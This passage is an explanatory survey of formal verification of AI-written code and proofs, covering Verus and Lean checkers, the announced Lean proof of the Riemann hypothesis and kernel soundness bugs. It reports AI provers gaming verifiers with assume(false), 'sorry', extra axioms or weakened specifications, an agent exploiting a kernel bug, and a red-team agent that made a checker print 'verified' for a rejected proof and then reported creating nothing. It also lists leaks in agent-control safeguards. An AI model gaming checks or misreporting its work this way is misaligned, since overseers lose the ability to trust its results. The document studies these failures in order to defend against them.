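Changing code can invalidate its proof, even if the program still does the same thing. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, moved the body of each function into a new helper function. Only 2.2% of VERINA's reference proofs still passed, compared with 10% to 25% of the proofs from three AI provers. For changes of this general kind, however, replacing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 reference proofs on which they tried it.

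### Passing the verifier without proving anything

A model rewarded for passing the verifier may learn to cheat. In the example above, it could replace the code in braces with this:

```
{
    assume(false);
    0
}
```

The command "assume" makes Verus accept a statement without proof, which is useful in unfinished work. But anything follows from a false statement, so if code assumes one, Verus will accept 0 as the larger of any two numbers. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system whose model learned to exploit this. Another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe.

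Lean's equivalent is the command "sorry", which fills a gap in a proof. A model can also add the desired conclusion as an axiom, weaken the specification, or make the compiled program run code that differs from the code in the proof.

Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if its theorem statement is byte-for-byte identical to the one their software generated. They also have Lean list every axiom the proof uses and allow only its three standard axioms, which excludes "sorry" because Lean records it as an axiom. They then check each proof again in a clean copy of the project. Ye and colleagues create a fresh project and copy in only the parts that the agent was allowed to edit. They also use a rule-based program and a language model to look for code that behaves differently from its logical definition.

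A program can pass verification without any cheating if nobody asked for a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published system in which a model writes code in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had one that used a definition from the separate specification.

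Vempaty and colleagues propose rejecting programs without such a reference. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it also rejects useful postconditions written out in full and accepts a reference to a definition that is always true. Running the specification on deliberately wrong outputs can expose a definition that is too weak. A later section covers the wider problem of specifications that miss the intent.

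### Checkers written by AI agents

Even without cheating, a pass from Verus depends on z3 being correct. In the November 2026 study described in the first section, Philipp had AI agents build checkers for the answers of SAT, SMT and answer-set solvers. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no person reviewed either. Almost all the agents used Claude Opus 5.5.

Answer-set solvers work with rules such as "a if b" and look for sets of facts in which every fact has non-circular support. For example, the rules "a if b" and "b if a" alone support neither a nor b. Security analysts can use these solvers to search for attacks on a protocol, where a result of "no answer set" means that no attack exists within the limits of the model.

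Philipp checked that each specification matched its intent, while other agents searched it for counterexamples. The specification was then frozen, and software prevented the agents implementing it from editing it, though they could report problems. The frozen specifications are about 2,500 lines of Isabelle, plus a similar amount that restates them for Verus. The agents wrote more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

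Most of the project's certificate formats have two checkers, written by separate agents. Isabelle generates the first from definitions that are proved sound. The second is a faster Rust program verified with Verus. The Rust checker for LRAT is about as fast as the fastest unverified one. A tool also compares the code with the project's list of what remains trusted, and fails if the code contains an unproved assumption that isn't on the list.

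Verus relies on z3, an untrusted solver, so the proofs of the Rust checkers depended on z3 too. The agents therefore modified z3 to supply a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. Verifying the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs produced 3,726 queries. Both SMT checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and a separate Isabelle checker for fixed-width numbers accepted the other 16. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus, so the argument isn't circular. The agents also used translation validation to confirm Verus's last step in producing each query, but its earlier steps remain trusted. Certification and validation together took 22 minutes, about as long as Verus itself.

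The agents also modified the answer-set solver clingo. Of 15,693 runs with supported options, 15,662 produced proofs that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. These runs and the 17 example programs came from the project's own development, so the results may not hold for other programs.

Agents carried out six independent reviews of the formal description of Verus's intermediate language. Four of the reviews found errors, although the validator had reported complete success every time. In one case, two trusted programs interpreted the same name differently, which let a false query pass as certified.

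### Faulty solvers and leaky safeguards

The defects that Philipp found in solvers and proof checkers include these:

| Tool | Defect |
|---|---|
| drat-trim (proof checker) | Reads −010 as −8, so it can see a contradiction that isn't there |
| lrat-check (proof checker) | Accepts an empty clause with no hints |
| lrat-trim (proof checker) | Accepts "x or not x" as a reason to fix the value of x |
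| z3 | Gives wrong answers about the sizes of finite sets |
| clasp, the solver inside clingo | Reports no answer set for a program that has two, and sometimes a wrong optimum |
| Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla | Misread which variable a name refers to |
| Sundance | Can prove a contradiction using an assumption that no longer applies |

Philipp reported most of these defects on November 18. Within three days, the clasp developers had fixed both reported defects, and the z3 developers had fixed two of three.

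Philipp then tested the project's own safeguards with deliberate attacks. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools that controlled the agents' work leaked in six places:

- The guard on frozen specifications blocked editing tools but not shell commands that changed the same files.
- The search for unproved assumptions missed assume(false) in an included file with an unusual extension.
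- It also missed an instruction to leave a function unchecked when the instruction was split across two lines.
- Seven meaningless tests passed, including an empty one.
- Agents ran the translation validator only because their instructions told them to. No tool required it.
- A change to the printing code, which Philipp's earlier fix didn't cover, could still make a checker print "verified" for a rejected proof.

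An agent playing the attacker had made a change of the last kind, then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the safeguards stopped all the known attacks. But the safeguards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could find another way to change a protected file.

### GPU kernels checked against PyTorch

A GPU kernel is a small program that many threads on a graphics processor run at once. AI models write these kernels to speed up other AI models, usually starting from a short reference program written with the PyTorch library. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents prove in Lean that a kernel computes the same function as its reference. The two programs look very different, because the reference may multiply two matrices in a single call while the kernel moves individual numbers between registers.

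LARK's certificate includes:

- a description of the inputs, their layout in memory and the number of threads;
- limits on the number of steps;
- a Lean proof that the GPU kernel has no data races, finishes without a fault and produces the result defined by the reference;
- a list of the remaining assumptions.

A data race occurs when one thread writes to a location that another may be using at the same time. In one matrix-multiplication example, a missing barrier lets a thread overwrite numbers that another is still reading. The program can pass every test if the threads run in a safe order, but LARK finds the conflict. Once LARK has ruled out races, an agent divides the program into segments and proves that the divided version is equivalent to the original. Agents then prove that the segments together match the reference.

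LARK's proofs assume that its models of the GPU and of the PyTorch reference are accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the modeled GPU operations with real hardware and found, for instance, that they had defined one operation as e^x instead of 2^x. LARK also treats numbers as exact, so its proofs don't cover rounding or overflow. The proofs also don't rule out writes outside the program's allocated memory.

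| GPU kernels | Model | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single operations in PTX (Nvidia) | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| The same operations in CUDA (Nvidia) | GLM 5.3 | 9 |
| The same operations in HIP (AMD) | GLM 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 combined operations in PTX | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| 10 adapted from production software | GLM 5.3 or Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 |

Two cheaper models verified only three of the 12 single operations in each language. The rejected production program had a real data race, but it was harmless because the program never used the value it read. Most of the production programs needed small changes in behavior, such as shorter index numbers, before LARK could handle them, and the proofs cover only the changed versions. LARK rejected all 42 GPU kernels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately broken.

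These proofs cost much more than the ones for VeriContest. GLM 5.3 processed about 300 million input tokens for each single operation it proved, and each proved GPU kernel in PTX and CUDA cost around $73. Opus 5.5 averaged 107 million for the combined operations, with spending limits of $100 to $200 each.

### Constructions that need no separate proof

Some designs found by AI are witnesses. A scheme for multiplying matrices is an example. Let A have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and B the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top-right entry of their product is af + bh. Strassen's method computes it as

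a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

It reuses both products for other entries, so it needs seven multiplications instead of eight. Expanding the formulas for all four entries proves that the method works for every pair of matrices. Freivalds's test, by contrast, checks the result of one matrix multiplication.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. A program checks the scheme by expanding its formulas and comparing the 4,096 resulting coefficients, each a sum of 48 terms, with those of the ordinary matrix product. This check doesn't show that 48 is the minimum. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

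Circuits usually need a separate proof that they meet their specification. In 2009 Stephanie Drzevitzky, Uwe Kastens and Marco Platzner proposed proof-carrying hardware for chips whose circuits can be changed after manufacture. Suppose the specification is "exactly one of x and y is true", and the producer supplies the circuit "(x or y) and not (x and y)". As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the recipient builds a formula from the delivered design. This formula is true when the circuit and the specification give different outputs. The recipient then checks the producer's proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means the outputs never differ.

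Eric Love, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris later applied the idea to circuit designs that companies buy from each other, using Coq proofs that a design obeys agreed security rules. These proofs don't cover faults or changes introduced during chip manufacturing.

### Certificates based on statistics

Some researchers also use the word "certificate" for statistical evidence. In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) asks when one prompt can replace another in an AI coding system without changing the results. A tester runs both prompts many times, groups the outputs by behavior and compares how often each group occurs. The certificate gives an upper limit on the difference at each stage, along with the probability that any of these limits is wrong. If the prompts initially differ by at most 0.02 and two later stages add at most 0.01 and 0.03, the probability of any final outcome changes by at most 0.06.

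Estimating one such difference to within 0.05 with four groups and 95% confidence takes about 18,500 runs of each prompt, according to Priami's formula. The result applies only to the model version and settings tested. It shows that the new prompt behaves much like the old one, including any mistakes, so it doesn't show that a particular program is correct.

By contrast, if a sound checker must approve every program before release, no program that violates its specification is released. If ordinary tests replace the checker, Priami's guarantee is only as good as the limit on how often those tests accept an incorrect program.

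*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) combines formal proofs with a language model's judgments. The model splits an answer into claims and judges whether documents support or contradict each one. Lean confirms that the system blocks the answer if contradicted claims carry too much weight. In a test, the system caught every contradiction Koomullil inserted but also blocked 6.4% of the answers it should have allowed. The proof covers the calculation and the blocking rule but not the model's judgments, which the certificate lists as assumptions.

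Koomullil also tested an agent whose proposed file changes go through a Lean-checked program, which allows only changes that meet stated conditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. It allowed the rest because the conditions didn't cover them.

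## Mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians were arguing about proofs that nobody could check by hand long before AI models wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring countries differ. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand local arrangements of countries, and a computer checked each one. People supplied the strategy, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out, but the result started a long debate about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof. Caution was reasonable, because Alfred Kempe had published a proof of the same theorem in 1879 and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years.

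Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture raised the same difficulty. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of the computer calculations. Formal proofs settled both cases. Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-color theorem in Coq (now Rocq) in 2005, and a team led by Hales finished one for the Kepler conjecture in 2014. The proof assistants checked the calculations as well as the written arguments.

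In both cases, the formal proof followed an argument that people had already written down. In November 2026, an important theorem appeared with a formal proof but no written argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) states that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

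On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It had about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules (files), with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from earlier in 2026, had 13 million lines, and mathematicians had known a written proof of that theorem since the 1990s.

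In a four-page note, Alpöge admitted to not having mastered much of the mathematics involved, and explained that posting a huge, unreadable document would have been inappropriate. (The note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and several reports repeated the figure. Alpöge later said it was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).)

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid?

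### Is it the right statement?

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n is different from c^n. The statement is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, and would only reject an attempted proof of it.

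For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for some natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Here 0 must count as a natural number, since n = 0 gives the first zero to exclude, −2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition, and since it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

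Alpöge also proved four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. People often call the Riemann hypothesis for these functions the generalized Riemann hypothesis, although that name can also cover much larger families.

Few open problems have such a short formal statement. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib, and a person has to read them to know what the statement means. The next section describes a similar difficulty with the classification of finite simple groups.

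### Does it compile, and what does it prove?

When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, it quickly used up the computer's memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no one could say anything about the proof until it compiled, and Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had isolated the code from the rest of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run programs, and code written by an AI could in theory delete files.

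Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the Riemann proof on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the 8,322 Mathlib files involved were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled the proof too.

An AI-written proof can compile without proving the theorem. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 proved 198 of 244 theorems in Rocq. Of the 46 failures, 20 compiled without errors. Fourteen of those used a command that accepts a statement without proof, and six redefined a type in a way that changed the theorem's meaning. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones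 and recommends a tool called Comparator for both.

Comparator needs a challenge file, which someone other than the producer should write. The file imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with the command "sorry" in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the producer's theorems have the same statements, including all the definitions behind them. If Alpöge's code had replaced the zeta function with one that has no zeros, the comparison would have failed.

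Comparator also checks which axioms a proof uses. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any type that has one.
- If a new type comes from grouping related elements together, related elements give the same element of the new type.

A separate program, con-leche, used its own comparison mode to go through the 51,692 definitions and theorems in the challenge file and confirmed that all five of Alpöge's theorems matched.

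### How a kernel checks a proof

Buzzard's last question, whether the proof is valid, is a question for the kernel. Lean treats statements as types and proofs as expressions of those types, much as LF does in proof-carrying code. Here is a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
fun h : p ∧ q => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel assumes that h is a proof of "p and q". Then h.right is a proof of q, and h.left is a proof of p. And.intro, which works like the "and" rule in LF, combines them in that order into a proof of "q and p". This matches the stated theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the producer had written h.left first, the expression would prove "p and q" again, and the kernel would reject it.

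Lean's kernel also has to do calculations and handle new types. To check a proof that 2 + 2 equals 4, for example, it evaluates both sides. When a user defines a natural number as either 0 or the successor of another natural number, the kernel generates the rule for proofs by induction.

The kernel must reject definitions that lead to a contradiction, because a system that accepts one contradiction can prove anything. Suppose someone defines a type called Bad, in which every element is a wrapped-up proof that Bad has no elements. If Bad had an element, unwrapping it would give a proof that Bad has none, which is a contradiction. This argument proves that Bad has no elements, but wrapping up that proof produces an element of Bad.

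### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, made with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

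A few days later, Lean's creator traced the error to the kernel's code for nested types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees (de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one, and the translation sometimes dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. This was a programming mistake, and Lean's logic was sound. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because an earlier stage catches the error, but a program can bypass that stage and send a definition straight to the kernel.

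Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel failed to check, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that Bailey had since fixed. In the disproof, that part contained an expression that the old copy wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these types is a translation of the kernel's, and an extra checker adds less protection if its developer copied the original.

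People then used AI to look for more faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that a later version of Lean fixed three more soundness faults, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that Rocq has had soundness bugs too, several of them in how its kernel handles recursive functions.

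AI agents that write proofs could also exploit such bugs instead of finding a valid proof. One of Lean's developers had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner started work on a more reliable checker five days after Kumar published the disproof. The first design justified every step in a simple form of set theory, so that each accepted proof would come with a second proof that it was right. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Breitner then switched to con-leche, a checker with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Compiler developers face the same choice between checking each output and proving the compiler correct once.

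Con-leche is written in Lean. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and its proof under heavy supervision from Breitner. The proof interprets every type as a set and every expression as a member of a set. It shows that whenever con-leche accepts that an expression has a certain type, the expression's interpretation belongs to that type's set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes in con-leche. Cai and colleagues' proof of Keel does a similar job for the proofs that accompany eBPF programs.

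The guarantee assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, that Lean's official kernel correctly accepted con-leche's proof, and that the compiler correctly translated con-leche into machine code. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean is consistent needs an assumption from outside Lean.

To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October 2026, Lean has included nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command runs them all.

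### Is the Riemann proof valid?

Sutherland published these results by 22:05 UTC on the day Alpöge released the proof:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| Nanoda, whole proof | Accepted | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, whole proof | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
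| Lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Con-leche and con-ron, versions included with Lean | Declined to check | Not applicable |

Lean4lean first stopped on five modules because they exceeded its step limit, and it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The last row shows a checker that is sound but incomplete. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of type in the proof. The newest version of con-leche did support it.

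On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then con-ron had also accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof that contained only plain data, so malicious code in the Lean source could not have interfered with them. According to Maier, Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported copy on November 22 because it can use only one thread.

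Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran Comparator on it with all the kernels included in Lean. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that after five hours Comparator had confirmed the statements and every kernel had accepted the proof.

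The exported copy of the original takes up 61.6 gigabytes, far less than the almost 200 terabytes of the SAT proof about Pythagorean triples, but running Comparator on it still takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Independent kernels currently read the entire proof from a text file each time, which won't work at that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

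### Do stored proofs make a system safer?

All these independent checks were possible because Lean stores its proofs. Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge, who created Isabelle, thinks storing them is a mistake. The alternative dates from the 1970s, when Robin Milner designed a programming language for proof assistants in which only the kernel can create a value of type "theorem". The kernel might offer a function that takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The language lets other parts of the program make theorems only by calling such functions. The system can therefore discard each proof as soon as it has the theorem, which saves a lot of memory.

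Two days after the Collatz bug report, Paulson compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The independent checker nanoda had also missed the Collatz error.

In his postmortem, de Moura argues that proofs should be stored. An attacker can bypass Lean's normal interface by writing compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel should therefore run as a separate process and trust nothing it receives, which means it needs a complete proof to read. He also points out that the Collatz disproof had to exploit two different bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

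Nanoda's success with Selsam's bugs partly answers Paulson's challenge. But Selsam was looking for bugs, so this doesn't show that a second checker has ever kept anyone from believing a false theorem. The Riemann proof is better evidence for de Moura's side. Without a stored proof, people could have rerun Alpöge's code in Lean, but they couldn't easily have checked the result with programs that share none of Lean's code.

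Paulson's second objection seems stronger. Systems that store proofs tend to build recursive functions and complicated types into the kernel, where a mistake can make the logic inconsistent. The Collatz bug was in the kernel's code for such types. Isabelle and similar systems derive these features from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation only causes a proof to fail. But a system with a small kernel could store proofs too, so this is an argument for simpler kernels, which Lean's developers are now working on. Paulson admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

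### Is a proof worth having if nobody reads it?

Some critics object to unread proofs even when the checkers are right. The best-known statement of this view is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a 1979 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read the proof, discussed it, found simpler versions, generalized it and used it, not because a formal proof exists in principle.

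DeMillo and colleagues give the example of two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who published contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group began to reconsider only when a third group obtained the American result. Even then, DeMillo and colleagues thought the theorem was much less certain than ones that people understood well.

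"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that proofs about programs can never earn the trust that mathematical proofs gain when other mathematicians read and check them, because program proofs are long and dull and nobody would read them. It describes a hypothetical programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof.

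For software, that prediction looks wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. AI agents wrote the proof, which has 1.6 million lines of Rocq and covers a kernel of 6,657 lines. The researchers did not have to read it because Rocq had checked it, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, and this work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. Users of such software need it to work and have little reason to care whether the proof is interesting.

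Mathematicians usually want more from a proof. DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three original critics, returned to the subject in November 2026, after OpenAI released the 722 mathematical papers discussed in the next section. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they repeat that a proof is a way for people to convince and teach each other. They make three main arguments, about definitions, trust in software and usefulness.

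Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces shows how mathematicians can make discoveries by examining definitions. The formula, vertices − edges + faces = 2, works for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of it gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century of argument and counterexamples to settle which solids the formula should cover. If an AI model fixes the definitions at the start and nobody examines them, that kind of discovery may never happen. This is a serious problem for new concepts, but a smaller one for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had studied for 167 years.

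DeMillo and Lipton argue that a checker merely replaces trust in a proof with trust in a kernel, a compiler and an operating system. They mistakenly add the AI model to this list, but a sound kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. They also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but de Moura's account shows that the two bugs were unrelated. Lean4lean would have been a better example. They are right that one false theorem in a widely used library could support any number of false results. However, an exported proof includes everything it depends on, so a repaired kernel can recheck all the old proofs from the axioms up.

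DeMillo and Lipton's argument about usefulness is harder to dismiss. They write that people learn nothing from an unreadable proof except that the theorem is true, and that students get no new ideas to use elsewhere. One reply is that for the Riemann hypothesis, this fact alone matters a great deal because thousands of conditional results would become theorems. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply and argue that the interesting mathematics in those results was valuable whether or not the conjecture was true.

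They also propose a test in which anyone with an important AI-made proof presents it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answers questions from the audience. The Riemann proof would probably have failed this test in November 2026 because, according to Maier, nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that the result was amazing, but that understanding is the goal.

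Yet human readers are not always better at deciding whether a proof is correct. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's proof was written for people to read but was still in doubt after months of reading, whereas the checks on the Lean proof took about a day.

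*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the Lean proof into 14 parts and links each one to the code. In outline, the proof shows that a certain sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout some very long ranges of numbers. A zero of the zeta function with a real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum over that limit, so no such zero exists. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so none of them has a real part less than 1/2 either.

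Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of an ordinary number theory paper, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the limit, but reduces the limit to 13 statements that it does not fully prove. For those, readers still have to rely on the Lean code.

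## AI outputs that a checker cannot certify

The Riemann hypothesis suits a proof checker because experts already agree on a short formal statement of it. Most requests to AI models have no such statement. Sometimes a formal statement exists but differs from what people meant. In other cases the claim concerns the physical world, nobody can define what counts as a good answer, or the user wants to rule out every kind of harm. A checker can often still confirm part of the claim, and people rely on experiments, reviewers or tests for the rest.

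### False statements and empty ones

The previous section's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fails to exclude zero, is a fairly harmless mistake. It is false, so every attempt to prove it would fail and somebody would look for the reason. A wrong statement that is easy to prove is more dangerous. Lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give an example in which the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd is mistranslated as "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." Lean accepts a proof because no prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers.

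AI translators can turn a false statement into a provable one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test with a deliberately wrong calculation, which says that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. All the specially trained translators in the study made such errors, and those best at translating correct statements made the most.

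### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles.

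Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Lean's kernel checked every step, so the formal statement is a theorem. Finding out what that statement means takes more work than it does for the Riemann hypothesis. As Buzzard explains on Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. In mid-November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Buzzard thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom had managed to prove the theorem.

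That evidence guards against a list that omits a finite simple group, but not against one that includes extra groups. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described a different group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad and also covered groups that are not simple, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the proof would still pass.

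Comparing Axiom's definitions with other people's could help with the second kind of error. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the sporadic groups and eight of the families and proves that they are simple. A proof that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups would confirm those entries. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), published seven years before Axiom's proof, states the whole theorem in Lean, without proofs. Someone could compare that statement with Axiom's in the same way.

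### Lean files that prove something else

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI said the models spent an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

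Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, a result Buzzard calls impressive but not the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard has the impression that the company released some formalizations before they were finished. A reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that it covers all the main results. That assumption matters because OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code after a sign error came to light.

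### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

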